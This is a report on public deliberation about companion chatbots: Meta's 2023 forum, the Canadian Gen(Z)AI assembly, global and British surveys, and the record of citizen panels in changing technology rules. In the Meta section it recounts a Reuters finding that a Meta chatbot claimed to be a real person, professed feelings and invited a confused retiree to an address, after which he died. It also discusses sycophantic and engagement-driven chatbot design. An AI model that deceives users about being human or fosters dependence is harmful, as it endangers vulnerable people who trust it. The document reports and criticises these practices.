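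*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives some reason to think that the American shifts were more than noise. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six language models. Most discussed proposals from past deliberative polls, including 34 from this forum, while a control group discussed travel. On those 34 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had among the forum's American participants. The control group showed no such pattern. The most likely explanation is that the arguments themselves tend to move people in a particular direction, although a chatbot may not be a neutral adviser on how to regulate chatbots.

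Meta described the changes more dramatically. Its announcement of the results, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), reported that participants' perspectives had changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. That number matches the result on a quiz question in Stanford's report, where the share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 20.5 points. The largest change on any proposal was about 16 points.

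The support for a friendship-only limit is real even so, and as Chang and colleagues point out, an opinion that people still hold after a weekend of counterarguments is worth knowing about. But Meta could have learned nearly as much on this question from an ordinary survey, because the controls ended up with almost the same view. Their average support for the limit was between 7.1 and 7.7 out of 10, compared with 7.6 to 8.0 among participants.

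### Who disagreed with whom?

Opinions differed widely within countries, especially in the United States. Before the forum, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to proposals on chatbot romance, any lawful use, and AI help with human relationships. If the gap on informed romance was 30 points, for example, the overall figure of 37 percent would mean that about 53 percent of younger participants and about 23 percent of older ones were in favour. The discussions narrowed these age gaps only slightly.

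American men were also about 20 points more favourable than women to informed romance, both before and after the forum. In Spain the gap shrank from 19 points to 12, mostly because women moved towards men's position. Brazilian men and women disagreed less overall, but their gap on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 points to 14.

The Spanish results don't fit a simple split in which young people want romantic chatbots and older people don't. Over the weekend, Spaniards aged 18 to 24 became less favourable to romance and to unrestricted lawful use, while those aged 25 and over became more favourable. But the Spanish group included only about 35 people aged 18 to 24, so a handful of them could have produced the change.

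People who had used a chatbot were generally more permissive than people who hadn't. In the United States, they were about 20 points more favourable to humanlike design and 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting informed users use chatbots as they like, including for romance. These gaps narrowed slightly as both groups moved towards each other. But users included anyone who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, and the published results do not identify people who had a chatbot companion. Even at Pew's 2026 rate of companion use, the American group of 393 would have included only about 16 companion users. The results are therefore very weak evidence of what companion users wanted, which matters to anyone who doubts that non-users should set limits for them.

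### What did Meta do afterwards?

In the April 2024 announcement, Broxmeyer highlighted majority support for humanlike chatbots and for memory, provided users are informed. Romance was not among the highlighted results, although the friendship-only limit had more support than humanlike design in every country.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, says the forum influenced notifications that tell users about AI, the company's approach to chatbot memory, and a decision to give AI agents "a more neutral user experience" by default. It also says that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed Meta's product strategy. Romance is again absent from the list. Meta does not give a product, a date or the text of a rule for any of these changes, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The company has been more specific about an earlier forum on virtual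 worlds, which it says played a direct role in adding a tool called mute assist.

The rules Meta actually used became public in August 2025. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), described an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed chatbots to engage in romantic role play with adults and to engage "a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", in products open to anyone aged 13 or over.

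Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages about children were errors that contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them. In a second article, Horwitz reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards, which makes the passages harder to dismiss as errors. The day after that article appeared, US senator Hawley (2025) demanded in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that the company preserve its records for Congress. Meta had not changed its rules on romance with adults when Reuters published.

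The document also did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or suggesting a meeting. Horwitz's investigation centred on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and had recently started having bouts of confusion. On Facebook Messenger he talked to "Big sis Billie", a variant of a character that Meta had launched in autumn 2023, the same season as the forum. The chatbot told him it had feelings for him, repeatedly said it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later, in March 2025. Meta declined to comment on his death.

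The chat had a notice at the top saying that AI generated the messages, and the letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name. Wongbandue therefore received the kind of disclosure that many forum participants seem to have accepted, a single notice at the start. The chatbot's first few messages pushed that notice off the screen, and its later ones contradicted it. A rule that required disclosure but let a chatbot deny being an AI would have done little to help him.

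Meta's rules for adults conflicted with what most participants wanted. In the United States, 73 percent had favoured training chatbots to stick to friendship, but according to Horwitz, the company's policies treated romantic overtures as a feature. Current and former employees told him the policies reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement. Two people said that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, scolded managers for being too cautious about companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.

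This does not prove that Meta ignored the forum. Its managers may have considered the result and decided that other things mattered more, or they may have been reassured by the 42 percent of American participants who would allow any lawful use. Meta gives no reason in either of its published accounts of the forum, and it had not promised one. Democracy Technologies reported that Meta ran the forum without any prior agreement about how it would follow up, and that some participants were unsure why the company was consulting them. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, told the publication that it was "totally understandable" for people to want to see that a company was committed to using the results.

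## What have other public panels and dialogues said about companion chatbots?

Meta's 2023 forum left gaps on children and long-term use. Three later exercises help to fill them: a youth assembly in Canada, an online dialogue across 70 countries and a survey of British adults. All three found concern about emotional dependence. Their findings on what adults should be free to do are less consistent, partly because the organisers put different questions to different kinds of people.

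No panel devoted specifically to companion chatbots seems to have reported by early December 2026. The closest is the Canadian assembly's forum on chatbots of all kinds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the Meta forum, held another deliberative poll in October 2025, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Its report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not chatbots. In 2026 the British government asked the public about possible age limits for AI chatbots, among other things. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) covers that open consultation, whose respondents were not chosen to mirror the population.

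### How Canada's youth assembly worked

Gen(Z)AI brought together 100 Canadians aged 17 to 23 for four forums between November 2025 and March 2026. Research centres at McGill University and Simon Fraser University ran it with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The first forum, in Toronto on 7–9 November, was about chatbots. The other three covered misinformation, data privacy and age checks.

The organisers advertised across the country and chose members from the volunteers by civic lottery, the Canadian term for sortition. Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gen(Z)AI*, the project's final report, that the lottery balanced members for gender, sexual orientation, ethnic identity and Indigeneity to match the host provinces. They do not list education or chatbot use. People who volunteer for a project on AI and online harms may well be more worried about both than others their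 age, and balancing on those four traits would not correct for that.

Case, in *Gen Z AI*, the report on the Toronto forum, summarises three expert talks that all 100 members heard online on the first day:

- Taylor Lynn Curtis, a software developer at Mila, explained how language models work, what they are good at, and risks such as manipulation and overreliance.
- Kris Perry, who runs Children and Screens, a nonprofit concerned with digital media and child development, described how flattery, humanlike design and the replacement of human contact can make chatbot use a problem for young people.
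- Meetali Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Project, described American lawsuits that blame chatbots for harm, including the suicides of young people. She argued that chatbots are products and that their makers must meet the same standards as other companies.

Hayes and Linley-Mota's team also list a fourth speaker, Maddie Freeman of the NoSo Connection Collective, who helped to lead question-and-answer sessions. Neither report lists anyone who makes companion chatbots or who spoke as a user of one. The strengths Curtis mentioned were tasks such as summarising large amounts of data, and Case's account of the talks doesn't mention the experiments in which companions relieved loneliness. The speakers seem to have told members much more about the harms of companionship than about its benefits, although members also received a written pack with a review of the research, which may have covered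 the benefits.

A company that disliked the results could also point to the project's funding. One funder, the Waltons Trust, had a place on the advisory board, and its representative runs a grants programme to reduce excessive screen time among children. There is no sign that this changed what members wrote. Still, the organisers could easily have invited a companion user to speak, which would have made the outcome harder to dismiss.

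Some panel members used chatbots themselves. Several described relying on them emotionally in ways they found hard to reverse, and could tell the other members what dependence felt like. Some Toronto members talked about using chatbots as "friendly ears". Members who were happy with their chatbots may also have spoken up. Case reports that the group acknowledged some helpful uses but largely found the technology addictive, intrusive and harmful.

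### What the Toronto members recommended

The 25 members from the Toronto area spent the second and third days together at the University of Toronto. In small groups, each with a facilitator, they listed the values they cared about, agreed on the main problems and drafted one or two recommendations for each. They then read and voted on one another's drafts. The other 75 members joined online on the third day to ask questions and suggest changes. A problem or recommendation went forward only if at least 90 percent agreed.

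Members listed emotional dependence first among the problems, followed by the loss of critical thinking and exposure to harmful content. They wrote that overreliance on chatbots can lead to a dependence that worsens isolation and contributes to mental health issues. Neither report describes the order as a ranking, so it does not show that members thought dependence was the most serious of the three.

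Their reasons were partly personal. Members had noticed themselves relying on chatbots by reflex rather than by choice, and they worried that younger people would come to see chatbots as more dependable than their friends. They also blamed the companies. They believed chatbots flatter people and seem to understand them because longer conversations are good for business, so they thought it unfair to expect individuals to resist.

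The members may overestimate how much the companies planned. Training on people's ratings can produce flattery without anyone intending to create dependence. But a company that knows about the effect can choose whether to reduce it, so the members could be right about who is responsible even if they are wrong about the motive.

They recommended that the federal government make AI platforms "address the addictive design of AI chatbots". They suggested content filters, an option to delete stored data, and settings that let users "determine levels of responsiveness and conversationality".

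The members thought it unfair to expect people to resist a chatbot that companies have designed to hold their attention, so it seems odd that these measures rely on the same people to open a menu and turn the warmth down. The settings would help someone who finds a chatbot too clingy, but would do little for someone who is becoming dependent and likes it that way.

The recommendation also doesn't mention any attachment feature apart from the stored data, so a company could not learn from it whether its chatbot may profess love, send jealous notifications or plead with a user who wants to leave. The 90 percent threshold may be one reason. Three objectors in a group of 25, or eleven in the full 100, could block a proposal, which favours broad wording that nobody strongly opposes. The Halifax forum on age checks came closer to a rule about chatbot behaviour when it recommended "reducing sycophancy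 and positive reinforcement in AI chatbots" for young users.

### The online vote and the government's response

From December 2025 to April 2026, the organisers put the recommendations on a website run by Make.org, a European company that builds tools for public participation. Anyone in Canada could vote and comment, and social media ads targeted people aged 17 to 23. Make.org's *Report on the Online Participation* counts 4,364 participants across all four topics, but only a few hundred voted on each Toronto recommendation.

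| Toronto recommendation | Agree | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ways to opt out of AI built into social media and search engines | 94% | 239 |
| Tools for reporting problems, with an independent body to receive the reports | 90% | 243 |
| A new independent regulator for AI safety | 81% | 222 |
| Measures against addictive design | 74% | 283 |
| Funding for education about AI | 62% | 219 |

The problem of emotional dependence did better in the voting than the recommendation on addictive design. Of 412 people, 84 percent called emotional dependence a top or high priority, although 94 percent of those who voted on critical thinking said the same of that problem.

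Only about 8 percent disagreed with the measures on addictive design and 18 percent were neutral, and some of these doubters seem to have found the measures too weak. Roughly a dozen of the 110 comments called for compulsory limits on use, and another dozen called for companies to design AI as a tool rather than a companion. One person objected that the proposal "puts the responsibility for use on users". Another suggested a daily cap on replies and a ban on chatbots claiming to be real people, both more specific than anything the Toronto members recommended.

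The percentages don't reliably measure what young Canadians think, because participants chose to take part and many seem to have disliked AI in general. In a fifth of the comments on education, for example, participants wanted the government to discourage people from using AI instead of teaching them how to use it. The vote was more useful as a source of amendments. Make.org's project page, *How can we ensure that the next generation helps shape the future*, said its analysis would help the forums strengthen their proposals. But that analysis began only in mid-April, and the recommendation on addictive design was unchanged in the final report of 23 April.

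On 30 April 2026, members gave their recommendations in Ottawa to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, and Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture. SFU News' *Canadian youth lobby Ottawa for action on AI safety and online harms* (2026), published the same day, mentions no commitment from either minister. The government was already preparing bills on online harms and privacy. According to Global News' *Young Canadians want AI companies to make chatbots less addictive* (2026), it was considering whether any age limit for social media should also cover chatbots.

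The timing was good for the members because Canada had no binding law on AI systems or online platforms. Hayes and colleagues point out that the previous online harms bill, which died in January 2025, covered only services where users communicate with one another, so it would have missed chatbots. A new bill could include them with a broader definition, but officials would still have to work out for themselves which features count as addictive.

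### What did the Global Dialogues find?

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI, held seven rounds of its Global Dialogues in 2025, with about 1,000 participants in each round and more than 6,000 people in 70 countries overall. These were collective dialogues, not mini-publics. Participants answered questions and gave their reasons online, without a panel's learning phase or joint recommendation. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* calls this "deliberation", but the percentages are safest read as poll results.

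Fifty-four percent of participants found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but only 17 percent found AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11 percent would consider such a relationship themselves.

They were much stricter about children. Although 81 percent saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, 87 percent feared emotional dependency and 73 percent supported actively discouraging attachment. The Collective Intelligence Project's earlier post, *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, describes this last group as wanting schools and parents to do the discouraging. They may also want companies to change their products, but the figure doesn't show that.

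Respondents were less worried about older people. When asked about using AI to help a lonely older person, only 12.6 percent thought the risks generally outweighed the benefits, and nearly a third said it depended on the individual.

The organisers describe their sample as representative of the globe, but two-thirds of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month, and 15 percent did so daily. In Pew's survey, only 10 percent of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice at all. The countries and the wording differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the dialogues attract people who already use AI a lot. In the Meta forum, people who had used chatbots were generally more permissive than people who hadn't. If the same is true of these participants, the 54 percent is probably too high for the general public, and support for protecting children may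 be stronger than it looks.

Parents were more likely than non-parents to use AI companions themselves (54.5 percent compared with 42.2 percent), and they were less strict about children's use. They may be less strict because they have seen their children use chatbots without much harm, or because people who use companions find it harder to object.

### Do regions really disagree that much?

The most striking result concerned AI's effect on personal relationships, where agreement ranged from 13 percent in Central Asia to 88 percent in Central America. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that universal, top-down rules for AI will fail because communities have fundamentally different values, which is a broad conclusion to draw from these figures.

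A round of 1,058 people in 70 countries averages about 15 people per country. Even if those 15 were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the whole round. A region with several countries would have more people, but perhaps not many more. One person in eight and seven people in eight would round to the two published percentages, though larger groups could also produce them. The post doesn't say how many people responded in each region.

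The organisers also picked out the question on which regions differed most, and then the two regions furthest apart on it. If opinion were evenly divided in each of a dozen regions, with 15 respondents per region, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest about 40 points apart. The reported gap is 75 points, so there may well be real differences between regions, but their size is very uncertain. A company could not use these results to decide that a chatbot should be more affectionate in Guatemala than in Kazakhstan.

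### What do people in Britain think?

*UK National Survey on Attitudes to AI Companions* (McStay and Bakir, 2025) is better suited to describing one country. A polling company asked 2,073 adults 22 multiple-choice questions on 10–12 December 2024. The sample matched the UK population on demographic traits.

Respondents saw some benefits, including less loneliness, but had significant concerns about emotional dependency, deception and risks to children. Most wanted regulation. Younger people were more familiar with companion chatbots and more open to them, while older people worried more about the effect on society.

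The most useful finding for rule-writers is the "moral threshold" described in *The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance* (McStay and Bakir, 2025). The acceptability of humanlike features depended in part on whether they left users unsure if the system had intentions or feelings of its own. On that basis, a pleasant voice might be acceptable, but a message saying the chatbot missed the user might not. A limit based on this threshold would have to consider what users come to believe, as well as what the company has told them.

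Many users are unsure whether AI can think or feel. In the Global Dialogues, 36 percent said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports on a separate survey of 1,009 British companion users aged 13 to 18, in which 56 percent believed that AI companions can genuinely think and nearly a quarter believed that they can feel.

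Those teenagers also described their use in less alarming terms than the Toronto members did. They used companions mainly to get advice, and only about 5 percent mentioned romance or sex. Two-thirds said AI had no effect on their friendships, while 7 percent were withdrawing into their relationships with it. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) adds that users valued expressing themselves without criticism. Teenagers may not notice a gradual effect on their friendships, so these answers don't rule one out.

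The survey counted general assistants as companions, and 78 percent of the teenagers used ChatGPT. This matters for the British government's plan, announced in June 2026, to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" in other chatbots. McStay argues that a rule about sexual role play would miss most of what teenagers do with AI, and that regulators should look at design that makes a system seem to care. He chaired the working group for the technical standard he recommends, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the survey supports his point about how teenagers use chatbots.

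### Where do the results agree and differ?

Participants strongly supported protecting children wherever organisers raised the subject, but the groups did not agree on how to do it. Most participants in the Global Dialogues wanted adults to discourage children from becoming attached to chatbots. The Halifax members in Canada recommended an age-verification system to restrict access to generative AI, but warned that age checks could endanger privacy and push young people towards less moderated services. Neither group had to choose between keeping children off a chatbot and making the chatbot less affectionate towards them.

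**Disclosure.** People in several of the exercises objected to chatbots that mislead users about what they are, but they differed over how much a notice can achieve. Many participants in the Meta forum thought a notice at registration was enough. The Canadian members, most of whom had grown up clicking through such notices, wanted to know what kind of system they were dealing with but doubted that better wording would solve the problem. In the Global Dialogues, one person in five would rely on emotional support from AI even knowing that it isn't "genuine", so a notice would not end their dependence.

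The Toronto members made no recommendation on romance between adults and chatbots, and the other results depend heavily on the question. In the Global Dialogues, 17 percent of people found AI romantic partners acceptable, but 37 percent of American participants in the Meta forum would let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. Part of the gap could be the difference between approving of something and allowing it. YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low*, which asked people about themselves, found a lower figure still, with 14 percent of British respondents saying they would be comfortable to any degree with forming a bond with an AI companion.

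People can sound much more favourable when asked about the future. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* reports another YouGov poll, of nearly 10,000 people in Britain, Germany, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. Almost half of those aged 18 to 34 thought "AI intimacy companions" would improve human happiness over the next decade by providing emotional support. But the category included sex dolls as well as chatbots, and people can expect a product to make people happier without wanting one themselves.

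**Older people.** Companions for older people appeared fairly uncontroversial in the Global Dialogues, but the British survey found concern about them. *Sussex AI Seminar* (Kossowska, 2025), a summary of a talk by McStay, lists whether companions are appropriate for older adults and for children among respondents' shared worries. The Global Dialogues question described an older person who was already lonely, which gives people a reason to say yes. National differences could also explain some of the contrast.

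Surveys in Britain and elsewhere tend to find young adults more open to AI companions than their elders, yet the Canadian youth assembly was the most critical of all these exercises. The two results are compatible if young people like companions but want companies to make them less addictive. The lottery may also have drawn from unusually worried volunteers, or the talks on lawsuits and mental health may have changed members' minds. The assembly's format could have contributed too, because it asked members to agree on problems and then propose solutions, which leaves little room to recommend keeping a feature that works well. The organisers' reports include no survey of members' views before the briefings and no control group like the Meta forum's, so there is no way to tell how much each factor mattered.

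## Have citizen panels on AI and other technologies changed any rules?

A few citizen panels have changed rules. A panel can do so only if its recommendation is specific enough to apply and someone with the power to apply it adopts it. Danish panels met both conditions in the late 1980s. Most panels on AI have produced general advice, reported to nobody who had promised to act on it, or both. Taiwan's 2024 online assembly is the most celebrated recent case, but a year before it met, the government had already drafted the main ideas of the law against fraudulent advertising that supporters often credit to it.

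### Where the method began

Denmark's parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. In 1987 the Board held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The lay panel was wary of genetically engineering animals, and parliament then left animal projects out of its first national biotechnology research programme. Two years later, after a conference on irradiating food to preserve it, parliament decided against general use of the technique but allowed it for dried spices.

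Both decisions were easy to apply because a research council can tell whether a project involves engineered animals, and an inspector can tell whether a food is a spice. The Board also had direct access to parliament, which had created it partly for this purpose. But the panels may not have caused the decisions. Danes were already uneasy about gene technology, and parliament had passed one of the world's first laws on it in 1986, so its members might have refused the money anyway.

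Other countries copied the format more easily than its link to parliament. The Science Museum and a research council held Britain's first consensus conference in 1994, on plant biotechnology. No minister had to respond to its report, and the conference had little visible effect on policy.

### What happened to the European panels on AI?

In early 2023, the European Commission convened about 150 people from all 27 member states for three weekends to recommend principles and actions for developing virtual worlds, the immersive online spaces that companies were then promoting as the metaverse. One of their 23 recommendations was a certificate for safe and trustworthy virtual worlds. That is fairly close to a rule, although someone would still have to write the standard and check products against it. In July 2023, the Commission published a strategy that drew on the recommendations and promised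 the public a "toolbox" of guidance, but it did not propose a new law.

Belgium's citizens' panel on AI had worse timing. The government brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, and asked for their view of AI's place in Europe. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March, halfway through the panel's work, so any recommendation would have come too late to change the text. The panel's messages were also broad, for example about educating the public, which left officials free to decide what would count as following them.

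The UK People's Panel on AI was much smaller. Connected by Data, a campaign group that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, recruited 11 people to follow the public events around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and give their verdict on what they heard. Their recommendations included a global governing body for AI with citizens among its members. The panel did not lead to any rules. No single government could have set up a global body, and the British government had not commissioned the panel or agreed to respond to it.

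Two smaller juries were more useful to a regulator. In 2019 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, worked with the Alan Turing Institute to ask citizens when AI decisions should come with an explanation if explainable systems were less accurate. Jurors mostly preferred accuracy for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. In its 2020 guidance, the regulator tells organisations to consider the setting when they decide what to explain. The guidance is not law, and officials may already have favoured this approach, but the jurors had answered a question the regulator needed to settle before writing it.

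In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) count the 2019 juries among the few held on AI, and describe a more recent one that they organised. They asked roughly 20 Brussels residents how an AI system should share out electricity during a brownout, when there is too little for everyone. The jurors decided which households should get priority, which values mattered most and what conditions would protect those values. An engineer could start work from a list of priority households, but the system was hypothetical and the organisers were researchers, so no electricity company was set to use the result.

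The two researchers acknowledge that the jury had other limits. The process gave people without technical training a real say, but it narrowed the problem they could discuss and discouraged some kinds of knowledge. The results also risked sounding like the generic ethical principles that the jury was meant to improve on. The criticism about narrowing the problem applies to any panel with a precise brief. A question about how an AI should ration electricity leaves little room for a juror who would prefer a person to do it, or who thinks the money should go on preventing brownouts.

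### Did Taiwan's assembly lead to its anti-fraud law?

By early 2024, scam advertisements on Taiwanese social media were using deepfakes, AI-generated likenesses of real people, to impersonate celebrities. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says in one account that the government texted 200,000 random numbers the question "What should we do together about deepfake fraud?" and chose 447 people who were statistically representative of the population. They met online in groups of ten, and Tang explains elsewhere that members had to persuade the other nine people in their group before an idea could go further. Tang has credited the groups with proposals such as making a platform pay when a user loses money to an unverified advertisement. Less than four months later, the legislature passed a law that can make platforms pay for such losses.

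The official records support only part of that account. If it is complete, Taiwan's assembly is the best example of a citizen panel changing the rules for technology companies.

**What the assembly discussed.** The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run a deliberative poll with the Stanford lab that had worked on Meta's forum. It took one afternoon, 23 March 2024. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four topics. The first was whether to strengthen self-regulation or government supervision of large platforms. The other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to "information integrity", to help users maintain it and to raise standards for it. Information integrity means, roughly, that people can rely on what they read and see. That includes deepfakes, but fraudulent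 advertising was not one of the four topics. In a different speech, Tang says the question in the text message was about "this new challenge to information integrity", which is closer to the official record.

**Who took part.** The 200,000 messages brought 1,760 valid responses, just under 1 percent. Of the 447 people who attended, 436 completed the surveys before and after (Liu 2024, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*). The organisers matched attendees to the population by sex, age and region, but they were not typical in other ways. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' official report, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, shows that 88 percent had been to college or graduate school. About 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the national figure of 54 percent that the organisers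 had aimed for. Twelve of the 44 discussion groups were made up of people working in digital industries.

Participants approved of nearly everything. After the discussions, 85.3 percent agreed that large platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2 percent agreed that the government should. At least 71 percent must therefore have agreed with both, so the results on this topic, the first on the agenda, don't help a legislator choose between the two. Substantial fines on platforms that damage information integrity by misusing AI had the support of 85.5 percent, down 4.4 percentage points from before the discussions.

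The largest change was on a proposal to make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. Support fell by 27.5 percentage points, to 55.6 percent. The ministry's analysis compares the same people before and after, with no control group, but a fall that large is unlikely to be only ordinary variation in their answers. Participants seem to have heard an objection they found convincing.

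What the assembly could have contributed to the law depends on what the government had already done about fraud. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *過勞的天平!正義如何伸張?* (2023), a report to legislators, dates the Cabinet's anti-fraud plan to July 2022 and a revised version to May 2023. Tseng and Huang, in *Executive Yuan passed draft amendments to "Three Anti-Scam Laws"*, summarise bills that the Cabinet approved in April 2023, one of which covered online investment advertisements. By October, the Taipei Times (2023) reported, the police could order a platform to remove a suspected investment scam within 24 hours or pay a fine.

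The last column of the table follows Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide to the 2024 law.

| Measure | Before the assembly | In the assembly's published results | In the 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying advertisers | In the April 2023 draft, for investment advertisements | Some support for giving every user an anonymous digital ID | Platforms must verify and disclose who placed and paid for an advertisement |
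| Removing scams | Within 24 hours of a police notice, for investment advertisements | Support for suspending users who seriously violate integrity standards | Within 24 hours of a notice, for any suspected scam advertisement |
| Compensating victims | Joint liability in the April 2023 draft, for investment advertisements | No proposal | Joint liability if a platform neglects its duties |
| Fines | NT$120,000 per violation, rising to NT$600,000 after the fifth | 85.5 percent support for substantial fines over misuse of AI | NT$200,000 to NT$10 million |
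| Labelling deepfakes | Not in the April 2023 draft | 88 to 90 percent support for labelling AI-generated content | Required in advertisements that show a person's likeness |
| Sanctions on foreign platforms | No special sanction in the April 2023 draft | Participants asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties on foreign companies | A representative in Taiwan; restricted traffic or blocked access in serious cases |

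The first three measures are the core of the law, and the government had proposed all of them for investment advertisements 11 months before the assembly. The 2024 law extended them to other advertisements, an important change that is not among the proposals in the assembly's published results.

The assembly could more plausibly have influenced the rules in the last two rows. Participants strongly supported labels on AI-generated content, and the law requires them in one setting. They also asked how fines could work against foreign companies, and whether a fine would deter a company that made more money by breaking the rule. The law's heavier sanctions address both concerns. But an experienced civil servant could have thought of the same problems, and participants may have come up with ideas that the ministry didn't publish. Drafts from just before and just after 23 March would be better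 evidence of the assembly's influence than any later speech.

The timing doesn't show whether the citizens' answers led to the fraud law. In April 2024, the Cabinet called ministries together to draft a law specifically on fraud (Taipei Times, 2024). It approved the bill in May (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*), and the legislature passed it on 12 July (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). Ministers could have moved so quickly because citizens had just given them a mandate, or because they already had most of the text. In its own report, the ministry claims less than Tang does. It says that the draft law corresponds to what the public expected, not that the public's answers produced it.

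The assembly had one direct consequence, a meeting on 17 April at which Tang presented its results to representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The transcript is public as the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang asked the companies to label AI-generated content, cite sources and suspend persistent deceivers. Meta's representative agreed that labels mattered but pointed out that AI-generated content isn't necessarily harmful. Google's representative described a labelling tool that YouTube had announced months earlier and launched in March. Neither company's reply included a new commitment.

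The law itself has had some effect. Its requirements to verify and disclose advertisers' identities took effect in January 2025, and in May the Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta over two advertisements that lacked the names of those who placed and paid for them. (Winkler Partners give the total as NT$1 million. An English notice from the ministry lists each fine as NT$50,000, but that is below the legal minimum and probably missing a zero.) The ministry reports that TikTok removed 45,063 scam advertisements in the six months to March 2026 after tip-offs from the authorities.

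Losses from online scams fell by half in the first year of the government's anti-fraud initiative, according to *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, an analysis from DKI APCSS, a US defence department institute. But the initiative also included AI tools for spotting suspicious bank accounts and a website where the public could report scams, so the advertising rules can account for only part of that fall, and the assembly for an even smaller part.

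### How often do governments adopt what panels recommend?

Sources differ on how much the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate changed France's rules. President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly selected people how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the officials who write regulations.

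In June 2020, Macron accepted 98 percent of the proposals, all but three. Ministers later counted a majority as wholly or partly carried out. Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted only about 10 percent as adopted without changes. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

These figures can all be accurate because they measure different things. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which in practice closed three routes. A minister can fairly call that proposal partly adopted, while a member who cared about emissions could just as fairly say that the government had kept the ban but removed most of its effect.

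The same problem would arise with companion AI. Suppose a panel recommended that chatbots never plead with a user who wants to leave, and a company then stopped its chatbots only from threatening self-harm. The company could report that it had acted on the recommendation, even though most of the pleading continued.

Another weakness of the international figures is missing data. In 2020 the OECD, a research and policy organisation for mostly rich countries, published a study of 289 deliberative processes. It had information on implementation for only 55 of them. In 76 percent of those, public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. The 55 may overrepresent successes, since organisers probably find it easier to report results when there are some to report. If none of the other 234 had reached that level, the share would be about 15 percent. The true figure is presumably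 somewhere between 15 and 76 percent, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether to commission a panel.

Publications from 2026 offer no better rate. *New Paper* (demnext, 2026), a July newsletter from the organisation DemocracyNext, cites evidence that panels reduce polarisation, build trust and produce well-reasoned recommendations. Those are good reasons to hold a panel, but its recommendations can still go unused. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) describes a recurrent complaint that nobody can trace what citizens' deliberations changed. Weinberg suggests that organisers and independent auditors use AI to match recommendations with later laws and decisions. This would make the counting easier, although somebody would still have to decide whether to count partial matches, such as two and a half hours instead of four.

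A Spanish study is more useful because it looked at individual proposals. Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues (2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes run by local governments. Only some of these processes were panels chosen by lottery. The researchers found what they called cherry-picking. Authorities were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely to do so if it had support inside the administration.

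### What sets apart the panels that changed rules?

In each successful case, a public authority had already decided to act, the question was fairly narrow, and the panel reported to people who could write the rule themselves or put it before a legislature. Denmark's parliament, for example, was about to fund a research programme, and the Information Commissioner's Office was about to write guidance.

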